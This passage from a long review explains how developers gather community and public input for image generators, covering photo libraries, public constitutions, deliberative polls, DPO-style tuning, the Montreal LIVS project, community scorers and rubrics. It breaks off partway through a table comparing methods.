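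The three organisations set different standards even when they used the same words. All three chose work as a theme. The American lead wanted ordinary jobs, including remote work, while the Kenyan lead for people of short stature emphasised leadership, for example by a politician, but also included tea pickers. The lead for blind learners wanted to show the range of work open to them, and included a DJ and a photographer. "Diversity" meant dress and traditions from 42 tribes in one Kenyan library, and age, race, kind of family and type of dwarfism in the American one. The leads of the two organisations for short people also preferred different terms, "people of short stature" in Kenya and "people with dwarfism" in the United States. A developer that treated dwarfism as a single category would have missed most of these differences.

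### Life as it is, or as members want it to become

The American lead described "separation staring", when people of average height gawk at someone with dwarfism. The researchers asked whether a generator could help by showing people with dwarfism as more fully accepted. She was open to this, but she also wanted some pictures to show the staring, because it is part of her community's history and still happens. She imagined someone like her searching for pictures and finding at least a few that were true to life.

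At the Nairobi workshop, urban members worried that pictures of blind people in the countryside would reinforce stereotypes. They also saw that leaving these pictures out would silence rural members, none of whom were there. The lead proposed asking rural members, and holding another workshop if the dispute continued. On later visits to the countryside, he met blind farmers, so he added farming to the library as a sub-theme. Even he and his colleagues had assumed that blind people didn't farm, which made a picture of a blind farmer harder to call a stereotype.

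His solution worked because the farmers' lives were both real and worth showing. It wouldn't work for staring, because pictures that show it and pictures that leave it out serve different purposes. A magazine reporting on prejudice needs to show it, and a children's book about friendship probably needs to leave it out. So a community's standard has to include both kinds of picture and some guidance on when to use each.

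A library of real photographs is also weighted towards the present, because photographs can only show what has already happened. The leads struggled to find pictures of activities that are still rare or that few people have recorded. The finished library for blind learners had only seven pictures of work in the digital economy, although its lead wanted to show that such jobs are open to blind people. If a developer trained a generator on that library without adjusting for the shortage, the training data would contain fewer examples of what the community hoped for than of what it already had.

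Thieme and colleagues have not yet shown how best to use the libraries to improve a generator. A later section traces the steps from stated values to changes in a model, both for the scorers trained on the leads' ratings and for a Montreal project called LIVS.

### What the methods cost, and how long the results last

| Method | People | Time and pay | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus groups (Qadri and colleagues) | 36 | Two 90-minute meetings, about $300 each | Faults, with explanations |
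| Co-creation and evaluation (Kiden and colleagues) | 59 | Two-hour workshops, then evaluations | A procedure for judging pictures |
| Local red teaming (Rastogi and colleagues) | At least 524 | 12 weeks, $120–150 each on average | 26,139 reported failures |
| Community Library (Thieme and colleagues) | 3 leads, plus the members they consulted | Three months at three days a week, under contract | A positive standard with 400 photographs per group |

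Red teaming is by far the cheapest per item. If 524 students received $120 to $150 each, their pay totalled $63,000 to $79,000, or roughly $3 for each reported failure. That excludes the lecturers' pay and the researchers' time. It also doesn't account for the strain on the students, which a later section covers. In Phagwara, about 39% of them used the counsellor the team provided.

The failures also become outdated quickly. Rastogi and colleagues say that their results depend on the particular models, filters and students, so nobody can reproduce them fully. The generator that produced the sheep in the operating theatre has since had several successors, so a developer would need to rerun the prompt to learn whether the fault remains. The prompts can be reused, which probably makes them the most valuable part of the dataset.

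A positive standard depends less on the generator. The Kenyan lead's rule that a blind person's hands should be on the braille device will still make sense when today's models are obsolete. But the standard took three people much of their working week for three months, covers only three communities, and will need revision as those communities change. Another lead from the same organisation might choose different photographs, and nobody has yet repeated the exercise to find out how different. Kiden and colleagues' procedure is the easiest to repeat because it has fixed steps and needs only a few evaluators, though different evaluators may reach different verdicts.

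A positive standard can also become a stereotype. If a generator showed every blind Kenyan as a cheerful student with a new braille device, its pictures would still misrepresent blind Kenyans, only in a different way. Lists of stereotypes and positive standards therefore work best together, and in practice people produce both at once. The lead for people of short stature in Kenya chose a photograph of footballers partly because it contradicted the assumption that short people can't play competitive sport. Nobody had asked her to list stereotypes, but she needed to name one to explain why the picture was good.

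### Do advocacy organisations speak for their members?

An advocacy organisation has its own goals, and the people who run it may differ from those it serves. Attendance at the consultations supports this worry. The organisation for blind learners exists mainly to help children and young adults succeed at school, but its workshop included no students or younger children. The American organisation has more than 7,500 members, but its lead consulted only board members and committee chairs. Of the three groups, they changed her themes the least, perhaps because the themes were right or because people who run an organisation tend to agree with its staff. Disabled people who belong to no organisation had no part in the process.

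Microsoft's team found all three partner organisations through its own connections, which adds to the problem. Thieme and colleagues themselves criticise a growing habit in AI research of letting people familiar with a group stand in for its members.

Thieme and colleagues defend the use of advocacy organisations on practical grounds. An organisation has a defined membership, so consulting it doesn't require assuming that all blind people share a view. It already has ways of communicating with its members and settling disputes among them. Its staff speak the local languages and know which members usually get overlooked. Thieme and colleagues concede that power within an organisation may be uneven and that no form of participation includes everyone, but they argue that this arrangement at least lets the community, rather than an outside developer, decide whose voices count.

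The reply is convincing when the alternative is a company picking individuals it likes. A developer could try to avoid the problem by dividing people into ever smaller groups, but Qadri and colleagues warn that every boundary excludes someone and that even a narrow group contains inequalities. The reply is weaker as a defence of any particular consultation, because an organisation may not have contacted overlooked members it could reach. The American lead, for example, presumably had some way to contact thousands of people.

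Developers can easily check for missing groups. Thieme and colleagues published a list of them along with the results, so another researcher or a dissatisfied member can see whom to ask next. Developers could also make part of the payment depend on reaching those groups before the library is final. In Kenya, a workshop had no rural members. The lead went to the countryside afterwards, and the library now has 13 photographs of blind people farming.

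## Can the general public help write the rules?

In the studies described so far, people mostly judged pictures, but a developer can also ask them to judge the rules behind the pictures. One rule covers millions of pictures that no rater will see, and it can address patterns that nobody can spot in a single image, such as how often doctors are women. But people can approve a rule without knowing what it will produce. For example, both Google's staff and the users who complained about Gemini's pictures of Vikings would have approved of a rule that "pictures of people should be unbiased".

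The main trials of public rule-writing have involved text models. Their methods might also work for image generators, but their findings about what people want apply to chatbots.

### A constitution by vote

In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained its models with Constitutional AI, a method in which the developer writes a list of principles, known as a constitution, and a model uses them to choose the better of two answers. Those choices then guide the training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes what happened when the public supplied the principles.

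The 1,002 participants matched the US adult population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company's tools didn't cover. The team screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. That is reasonable for a chatbot study, but a study of image generators that used the same filter would exclude some people who appear in the pictures without ever using the product.

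Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The team seeded it with 21 examples. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team then cut the statements to 275 by removing or merging duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and suggestions that a constitution couldn't implement, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

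To choose among these statements, the team sorted voters into two groups by how they had voted, estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement, and multiplied the two shares. If 95% of one group and 50% of another group half its size agree, overall support is 80%, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48, which is below the cut-off of 0.723. The team chose that cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, because a list of similar length was less likely to disrupt training. Staff then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, changing "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful".

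*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares partly answers this, because it protects a minority large and distinctive enough to form its own voting group. It does little to protect a small minority spread across both groups. If 2% of each group were blind, and all of them rejected a statement that 90% of the others accepted, the statement would still score about 0.78 and pass.

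About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large reduction for disability, and did about as well on language and mathematics. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

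These differences fit the two lists, but the team had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely such a model follows any particular principle. The constitution also didn't rank its principles, so the model had to settle conflicts between them.

It is encouraging that participants agreed on most statements, but general statements are easy to agree on. One principle in the public's constitution is to choose the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible". That principle doesn't specify what share of the nurses in an image generator's pictures should be women, and the people who voted for it might give very different numbers.

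### From rankings to the Model Spec

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people to judge example answers rather than read its long Model Spec, then worked back from the examples to the rules. The researchers recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their views in their own language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and gave reasons.

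A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement between people's rankings and one model's interpretation of OpenAI's rules, not public approval of the rules. Another model might interpret them differently. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model had earlier been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it applied the Spec. It may have agreed with participants partly because it had learned what people like. OpenAI's staff also chose the prompts, so participants could not raise a subject that the staff had overlooked.

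The researchers tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In the automated version, a model studied the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether the changes brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against the reasons participants had written. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, something the automated version had missed. But no researcher could read a million people's responses this way.

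OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some of the proposals for the next release of the Spec, deferred others, and set others aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. Some proposals only clarified wording that already matched what participants wanted, while others would have changed a principle. OpenAI warned that it was less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, with platform-level rules at the top.

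The company's stated reasons for caution concern political persuasion and erotica. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so they were not prompted to consider how someone might use a permissive rule to target millions of voters. They also judged erotica without weighing children's safety. These are fair points, but both subjects are among those on which participants disagreed most with the Spec. The refusal rules for image generators cover many of the same subjects, so a similar study of images would probably have the same limits.

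OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, and it lists this as a limitation of the study. A participant might have ranked a blunt answer last because it was rude or because it was wrong, and only that participant could have said whether the new rule captured the objection.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) made some of the reasons public by releasing the criteria that participants in the same study had used. For each prompt, people saw six criteria and rated each from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to 10 (the answer should do this). They could also write and rate their own. After cleaning, the dataset has 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the answer should leave out moral and religious commentary, while another is that it should include the Islamic context.

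The full version of the dataset keeps such conflicts. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and it tends to reflect the dominant views. When 982 people ranked new answers, individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Averaging people's rankings for each prompt raised the match to about 75%, so the criteria predict the group's preferences better than an individual's.

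The full version weights each criterion by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one with the same average rating from a single person. Hitzig and colleagues didn't show the criteria that participants wrote to anyone else, so each had only one rating, and participants had no chance to persuade others that their criteria were important.

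### What discussion changes

Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues that people affected by a policy should be able to discuss its contents and understand the reasons for it. One established format for such deliberation is Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s and which organisers have used in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Democracy Technologies. Participants answer a questionnaire, discuss the subject using balanced information, and then answer the questionnaire again.

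Meta used this format for a Community Forum on generative AI in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) reports on 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The participants considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, none of which concerned images.

The polling company YouGov asked just over 16,000 people whether they would like to take part, and about a third were interested. The organisers invited some of these and assigned others to a control group, which only answered the questionnaires. About 39% of those invited turned up. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to match each country's population and consider them generalisable. Weighting can correct for an excess of graduates, but it can't fully correct for the fact that everyone who attended was willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

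Participants received background material, vetted by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against each proposal. They met by video in small groups, where software managed the speaking queue, prompted quiet members to speak and intervened if people were rude. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, heard the answers in a plenary session, then resumed its discussion.

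Some opinions moved a long way:

| Share in favour, before → after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind users with every answer that they are talking to a bot | 28% → 27% | 20% → 12% | 22% → 6% | 34% → 19% |
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| Make chatbots human-like | 48% → 48% | 42% → 40% | 38% → 54% | 39% → 43% |
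| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | 66% → 73% | 61% → 66% | 68% → 66% | 63% → 67% |

Many participants moved from favouring a constant reminder to favouring periodic ones, probably because the constant reminder sounded prudent until they imagined receiving it with every reply. Discussion didn't bring the countries together on everything. Participants in Spain swung towards human-like chatbots, while those in Germany moved slightly away from them. The share of participants who could say what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" also rose by between 16 and 21 percentage points in Germany, Spain and the US.

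People need that kind of knowledge even more for image defaults, because few of them have seen 20 pictures made from the same prompt. But discussion is expensive, and whoever writes the briefing has a lot of influence over it. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) adds that deliberation lacks two strengths of voting: it doesn't scale well, and it offers no mathematical guarantees about the outcome. (A later section deals with voting rules.)

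Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presents the forum as a complement to advice from experts and other stakeholders. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes another forum, which Meta held in October 2024, on AI agents that act on a user's behalf.

### A nurse and a chief executive

In at least one project, researchers have asked members of the public to decide something about image generation. *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026) describes a website called Inclusive.AI, which the researchers built and invited 177 people to use. An OpenAI grant paid for the project, according to Penn State's *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*. The paper's results table lists 102 participants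 in a round for people from the Global South, mainly South Asia, and 75 in a round for blind people in the United States. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, a Facebook page and direct messages. Participants had to already use generative AI, and each received $40 for about an hour.

The session began with a picture that DALL·E had made from the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO", which showed a woman as the nurse and a man as the CEO. A chatbot asked each participant whether the picture should look different and why. Participants then discussed the question in an online forum.

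Many participants didn't object to the stereotype. One American thought that pictures should reflect statistics and that the nurse should be a woman because 86% of nurses are. A participant from the Global South said that almost 100% of nurses in their experience were women. Others cared more about representation than about statistics. Some participants from the Global South noticed that the nurse and the chief executive were standing improperly close together, which the researchers had not asked about. People in both groups wanted the generator to offer several different pictures to choose from.

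They finally voted on a proposal called "Update Current AI Model", which had four options. Participants distributed tokens among them. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two voting methods, and gave them either equal numbers of tokens or an unequal split in which a fifth of the voters held 80%. Averaged over these conditions, the options received the following shares of people's tokens:

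| Option | Global South | Blind people in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current model | 13% | 10% |
| Use additional information about the user | 21% | 22% |
| Track and apply the user's preferences | 32% | 34% |
| Add flags or tags to requests | 24% | 33% |

The columns add up to less than 100% because the published averages do. The voting method seemed to affect the Global South results, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included an interaction between the method and the token split.

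The vote shows that few people wanted to leave the generator as it was, but little else about what they wanted to see. In their interim report, *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues framed the question as how to balance diverse and uniform pictures for prompts such as "CEO" and "nurse". None of the four options sets that balance. Two instead use information about the user, which some participants disliked because of privacy or because they feared seeing only people like themselves. Sharma and colleagues drew the options from the discussions, but none offered several varied pictures, which many participants had asked for.

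The choice of participants also fits the question poorly. The question was about how generators show women and men at work by default, but 60% of the voters were men, and the researchers didn't set out to recruit any nurses. Blind people and South Asians have a strong claim to a say in how generators depict them, but this ballot asked about something else. Inclusive.AI worked well as a test of whether people can discuss and vote on a generator's behaviour in an hour, but its results give a developer much less help in deciding what a nurse should look like.

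*Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024) used the same platform for questions about how models interpret political videos, not how they generate images.

### What a vote on image defaults would need

Participants would need to compare sets of pictures. For the prompt "a nurse", one set could show only women, another could match the 86% that the American participant mentioned, and another could show equal numbers of women and men. Sets of four pictures would be too small, because a generator that draws a woman 86% of the time would produce four women in a row on 55% of attempts (0.86⁴). With 20 pictures, that falls to 5%. The organisers would also have to keep the pictures equally attractive, or people might choose a set for its looks rather than its mix of women and men.

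Organisers should present each option with its drawbacks, as Meta's forum did with its proposals. Depicting equal numbers of male and female nurses would show men that they can be nurses but would misrepresent who does the job today. Matching the statistics requires choosing a country, and the user's own country can be used only if the generator knows where the user is. For refusal rules, organisers can give figures for the drawbacks, since OpenAI, when testing its GPT-4o generator, counted both the violations that stricter refusals prevented and the permitted requests that they blocked. Members of the public can sensibly debate whether such a trade-off is worthwhile without knowing how the filters work.

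A random sample will not contain enough of the people the pictures show. If a condition affects one person in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including anyone who has it. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a comment on OpenAI's grant programme, points out that many complaints about misaligned AI concern the treatment of marginalised groups, so this gap affects the cases that matter most. Organisers could invite people with the condition to help write the briefing, answer questions in the plenary sessions and sit in the small groups. Giving them extra votes would make the sample less representative of the public. Reporting their votes separately avoids that problem and shows when the majority has outvoted the participants the pictures show.

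Participants should be able to add options before the vote, as they could on Polis. Someone would then have added "show me several different nurses" to the Inclusive.AI ballot.

After the vote, the developer would write the rule, generate new pictures under it and show both to the same participants. Checking pictures takes less effort than checking text, because a person can look over 20 pictures of nurses in a few seconds but needs several minutes to read 20 answers about universal basic income. If people who voted for "a realistic mix" reject the resulting pictures, the developer can change the rule before releasing the model.

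## How do stakeholders' values become a change in the generator?

An image generator's pictures depend on billions of numbers, called weights. If a workshop or a vote decides that pictures should be "respectful" or show places that are "easy to get around in a wheelchair", no one can edit the weights by hand to match. A developer can change the weights by training, which requires turning people's views into something a computer can calculate with. The developer can also leave the weights alone and change the prompts that go in or the pictures that come out.

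### From choices to scores

Most training on preferences starts from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every picture a score, *r*, and assumes that the probability of someone preferring picture *a* to picture *b* depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%.

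Nobody knows the scores in advance, so the developer trains a scorer to estimate them from people's choices. For each pair, the scorer rates both pictures, and the developer calculates the loss, −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)). The loss is 0.31 if the preferred picture is rated 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it is rated 1 point lower. Training adjusts the scorer to minimize the average loss.

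The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The scores, like the choices they are based on, therefore don't show whether either picture is good. The formula also gives each picture a single score for everyone, so a result of 73% could mean that everyone slightly prefers *a* or that 27% of people strongly dislike it.

The developer can then tune the generator to produce pictures with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, describes this approach as unstable and expensive, and notes that the score only approximates what people like. If the scorer is flawed, tuning may raise the scores while making the pictures look worse.

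### Training without a scorer

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer of text models can skip the separate scorer. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal of a high average score with a penalty, weighted by a number β, for departing from the original model. The model that best meets this goal has a known form. It gives each output *x* the probability

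π(*x*) = π₀(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

where π₀ is the original model's probability and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. All of these depend on the prompt. Solving for the score gives

*r*(*x*) = β log(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)) + β log *Z*

*Z* is far too expensive to calculate, but it is the same for both outputs in a pair, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the gap into Bradley and Terry's formula gives the DPO loss:

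Loss = −log σ( β log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

The change in an output's probability now serves as its score. At the start of training, the tuned and original models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one, the gap is log 4, σ gives 80%, and the loss falls to 0.22. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on each update.

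Nobody can calculate π(*x*) for a diffusion model in practice, because the model could reach the same picture from random noise by countless routes, and the picture's probability is the total over all of them. In 2023, Bram Wallace and colleagues proposed Diffusion-DPO, which instead measures how well the model removes noise. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) explains that this is a reasonable substitute because a model's denoising errors, suitably weighted, approximately measure how likely the model is to produce a picture.

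Each training step takes a preferred picture and a rejected one and adds a known amount of random noise to both. The model in training and a frozen copy of the original each predict the noise, and the developer measures their squared errors. Let *E*(preferred) be the new model's error on the preferred picture minus the frozen copy's error, and define *E*(rejected) in the same way. In the form given in *CPO* (2025), the loss is

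Loss = −log σ( −*k* [*E*(preferred) − *E*(rejected)] )

where *k* combines β, the number of denoising steps and a weight for the current step. If *k* is 50, and the error falls by 0.01 on the preferred picture and rises by 0.01 on the rejected one, σ gives 73%. Since the generator makes pictures by removing noise over and over, these small changes steer it towards pictures like the preferred ones, as *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes.

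The loss can also fall while the model gets worse at both pictures. If the error rises by 0.01 on the preferred picture and by 0.05 on the rejected one, σ gives 88%, which looks like progress. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that pushing too hard against rejected pictures damages the preferred ones in practice. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) reports a toy experiment with eight clusters of points, half of them labelled as preferred, in which the tuned model missed the ideal result and, with too much training, lost much of its variety.

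Neither formula has a place for the reason behind a choice, such as the steps at the entrance to a square.

### Montreal's public spaces

In *LIVS* (Local Intersectional Visual Spaces), Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed residents' ideas from workshops to a tuned generator. The pictures showed places such as parks, squares and metro stations. The team contacted 100 community organisations in Montreal and worked with 30 of them over two years, including a Congolese community centre, a women's centre and an LGBTQ+ centre.

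Across six brainstorming workshops, 28 people looked at 16 pictures of existing public spaces, two at a time, and described their reactions. Their descriptions produced 634 concepts, such as lighting, seating and multilingual signs, which the team merged into 35. Participants in a further workshop and 34 interviews then ranked these 35 concepts and refined them into six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

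In another workshop, small groups of residents, each with a computer scientist and an urban architect, wrote 440 prompts, and GPT-4o added about 2,910 more. Stable Diffusion XL, a generator from 2023, produced up to 20 pictures for each prompt, and the team used software to pick the four that differed most.

Eighteen people then compared the pictures in pairs. For each pair, the rating website showed three of the six criteria at random, because people in a trial had found six too many. Raters answered with a slider that ran from −1 (the left picture is much better) to +1 (the right one is much better). After cleaning the data, the team had 35,510 comparisons for training.

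DPO requires one winner per pair, so the team kept only the direction of each slider rating and chose the image favoured on most criteria. For example, a wheelchair user might compare a plain, step-free square on the left with a pretty one on the right that has steps at its entrance. She might give +0.1 for comfort, +0.1 for invitingness and −1 for accessibility, where positive ratings favour the right. The right-hand image would win by two criteria to one, so training would favour the square she can't enter. Averaging her ratings would give about −0.27, which favours the left.

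The label does not record how strongly she objected or which criterion she objected on. If the website had not selected accessibility as a criterion for that pair, which would happen about half the time, she could not have rated the pair on it. The team also did not use neutral ratings in training.

Mushkani and colleagues then collected 2,200 new comparisons between the tuned model and the original. About 700 favoured the tuned model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 favoured neither (these rounded counts add up to 2,100). When raters chose one of the two, they chose the tuned model 70% of the time, which is a score gap of about 0.85 in Bradley and Terry's formula. If each neutral rating counts as half a win for each model, the tuned model's share drops to about 60%.

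The tuning helped, but raters had no preference in about half the comparisons. The team suggests that some changes were too subtle to notice and that some pictures were truly balanced. The tuned model did best on comfort and invitingness, which also had the most definite ratings in the training data, and the team thinks more data might improve the other criteria. That may be too hopeful. Raters probably gave more definite answers on comfort because benches and shade are easy to see, and more ratings won't make it as easy to see whether a square is inclusive.

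Most participants modestly preferred the tuned model, but two who had joined late and missed the main workshops did not. The workshops may have taught the others what to look for, or spending months on the project may have inclined them to see an improvement, but two latecomers are too few to tell.

### Stairs in an accessible mall

One prompt was "a shopping mall with wide aisles, ramps, and accessible restrooms". The original generator drew few ramps. A version the team tuned only on the accessibility ratings added more stairs. The version tuned on all six criteria drew wider walkways, but its ramps were still unclear.

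The stairs probably come from the pictures people compared, all of which were made by a generator that was bad at drawing ramps. The majority label can't explain the stairs, since the version that drew them learned from accessibility alone. DPO learns from people's choices between pictures, so if neither picture in a pair has a usable ramp, the model learns nothing about ramps from that choice. The wheelchair user might pick the one with a smoother floor, and the model would learn about floors. The tuned models did produce smoother surfaces and clearer paths, but ramps, tactile paving and multilingual signs appeared inconsistently.

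Part of the meaning of diversity was lost before training began. The paper defines diversity partly as "representation of different demographic groups", but the written instructions told raters to judge the urban space and disregard any people or animals in it. A rater who followed them could not reward a picture for showing a varied crowd. When the team tuned a version of the generator for diversity and prompted it for a metro station, the people in the image were only modestly more varied. Raters could explain their choices in comments, but these were optional and did not count towards their quota of comparisons.

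Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge most of these losses, including those from the majority vote, and suggest training methods that keep the criteria separate. They call LIVS a dataset for pluralistic alignment, which would take several conflicting sets of values into account. That description fits the dataset better than the tuned model, because the dataset still contains the separate ratings, which another team could use differently.

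### A judge for each community

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* trained a separate scorer for each community on 1-to-5 ratings from that community's lead. One lead supplied fewer than the planned 300 ratings, and the paper describes the resulting scorer as unreliable.

The researchers started with Phi-4-Multimodal, a fairly small Microsoft model that takes pictures and text, and trained it to predict the lead's rating from a picture and its prompt. Training took from just under two hours to three hours and 20 minutes on a single GPU, depending on the community. To test the scorers, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts for each community, such as "A blind person cooking", and had the leads rate 90 to 120 of the resulting pictures.

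They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the number of picture pairs that the scorer and the lead put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judge | Blind people, Kenya | People of short stature, Kenya | People with dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
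| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Same model without the lead's ratings | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| LLaVAScore (match with the prompt) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| HPSv2 (general human preferences) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.50 means the scorer orders about 75% of pairs the same way the lead would, and a τ of 0.22 means about 61%. Guessing would give 50%.

The improvement over the untuned model was statistically significant for all three communities. The improvement over LLaVAScore, the best standard metric overall, was not significant after correcting for three comparisons. With so few test pictures, a real improvement could easily fail to reach significance, but a developer can't yet be confident that 300 ratings from a community lead work better than a free metric. The ratings did clearly better than HPSv2, at least in the raw numbers. HPSv2 was trained on a large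 number of people's choices between pictures, but its rankings for Kenyans of short stature were almost unrelated to the lead's.

The lead's consistency limits how closely any scorer can match their ratings. When the lead for blind Kenyans rated some pictures again after six months, agreement between the two rounds was 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the scorer's agreement with the lead was 0.24. The lead lowered several ratings the second time because they noticed errors such as a blindfold or an implausible guide dog. The scorer had learned from the first, more lenient round.

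The researchers also tested the scorers as filters that pass only pictures with a predicted rating of 4 or 5. The untuned model passed 95–100% of the pictures that the leads rated poor (1 or 2). The Community Scorers passed only 20–50% of these, along with 69–90% of the good pictures. If half of a generator's pictures were good and half poor, the share of good ones among those that passed would rise from about 50% to between 58% and 82%.

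Such a filter would still need another one in front of it to remove the worst pictures. To protect the leads, the researchers had removed most of these by hand before the rating, including ones that erased the disability altogether or gave people with dwarfism beards and pointy ears, and they warn that the scorers may be unreliable on such pictures. They mention training generators as a possible use but tested the scorers only as judges and filters. Tuning a generator against a scorer with a τ of 0.22 would probably magnify the scorer's mistakes.

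### Rubrics

A developer can't tell what to fix from a single score from 1 to 5. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) turned conversations into lists of yes-or-no questions. They held hour-long online workshops with 10 blind or low-vision people in the UK, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. Each community discussed two objects, such as a guide cane or a *Chundan Vallam*, the long snake boat raced in Kerala.

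Participants said whether each picture could represent the object to the public, and why. They then listed what mattered most. The researchers used these answers to write a rubric of 5 to 10 core features for each object. A guide cane, for example, must have white sections on its body and a tip at the bottom, and must not have a curved handle or candy-cane stripes. A picture passes only if it meets every criterion.

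The rubrics include preferences as well as facts. Braille notetakers come with either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, but blind participants consistently preferred pictures with the braille keyboard, partly because they want more public spending on accessible technology. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write a rubric, the rubric required the notetaker to have a screen "for visual feedback", which is useless to a blind person.

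The researchers also left contested points out of the rubrics. For example, they omitted red reflective tape on canes because participants disagreed about whether it was acceptable. Johnson and colleagues admit that dropping such points can favour the dominant view within a community. The pass rule is also strict. A rubric like the one for canes would fail a respectful picture of a student using a braille device in a Kenyan classroom if the device was slightly wrong, even though the Kenyan lead for blind learners would rate the picture highly.

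When the researchers applied the rubrics by hand, the results matched the participants' majority view for over 80% of the workshop pictures. This was an easy test, because the rubrics came from discussions of the same pictures. In a harder test, GPT-4o, now an old model, applied the rubrics to 50 new pictures of each object, and its judgments matched a researcher's for 78–88% of them.

Those figures make GPT-4o look like a better judge than it was, because most of the pictures were bad. Only 8% of the notetaker pictures passed the researcher's check, so a judge that failed every picture would have been right 92% of the time, compared with GPT-4o's 82%. Such a judge would have beaten GPT-4o on four of the six objects and tied with it on a fifth. The researcher failed every snake boat picture, but GPT-4o passed 17% of them.

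The model's accuracy varied widely between questions. It agreed with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether the braille was valid and 43% on the shape of the boat's stern. Many of the features it judged badly were ones participants had called highly important. Scoring each question separately, instead of giving a single score, would let a developer use a model to check colours and pay people from the community to check shapes.

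### Tuning, filtering, rewriting and written rules

These projects used people's views to tune a generator, filter its pictures or judge them. A developer can also put those views into a written rule or into the instructions for a model that rewrites prompts. The ratings in this table are inferences from the projects, because none of them tested the four methods side by side.

| Method | Cost | Reversibility | Fidelity to what people said |
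|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | High: many ratings and a training run, repeated for each new model | Medium: the developer can restore the old weights but can't remove one criterion | Can change what the generator draws, but loses reasons and often strength of feeling |
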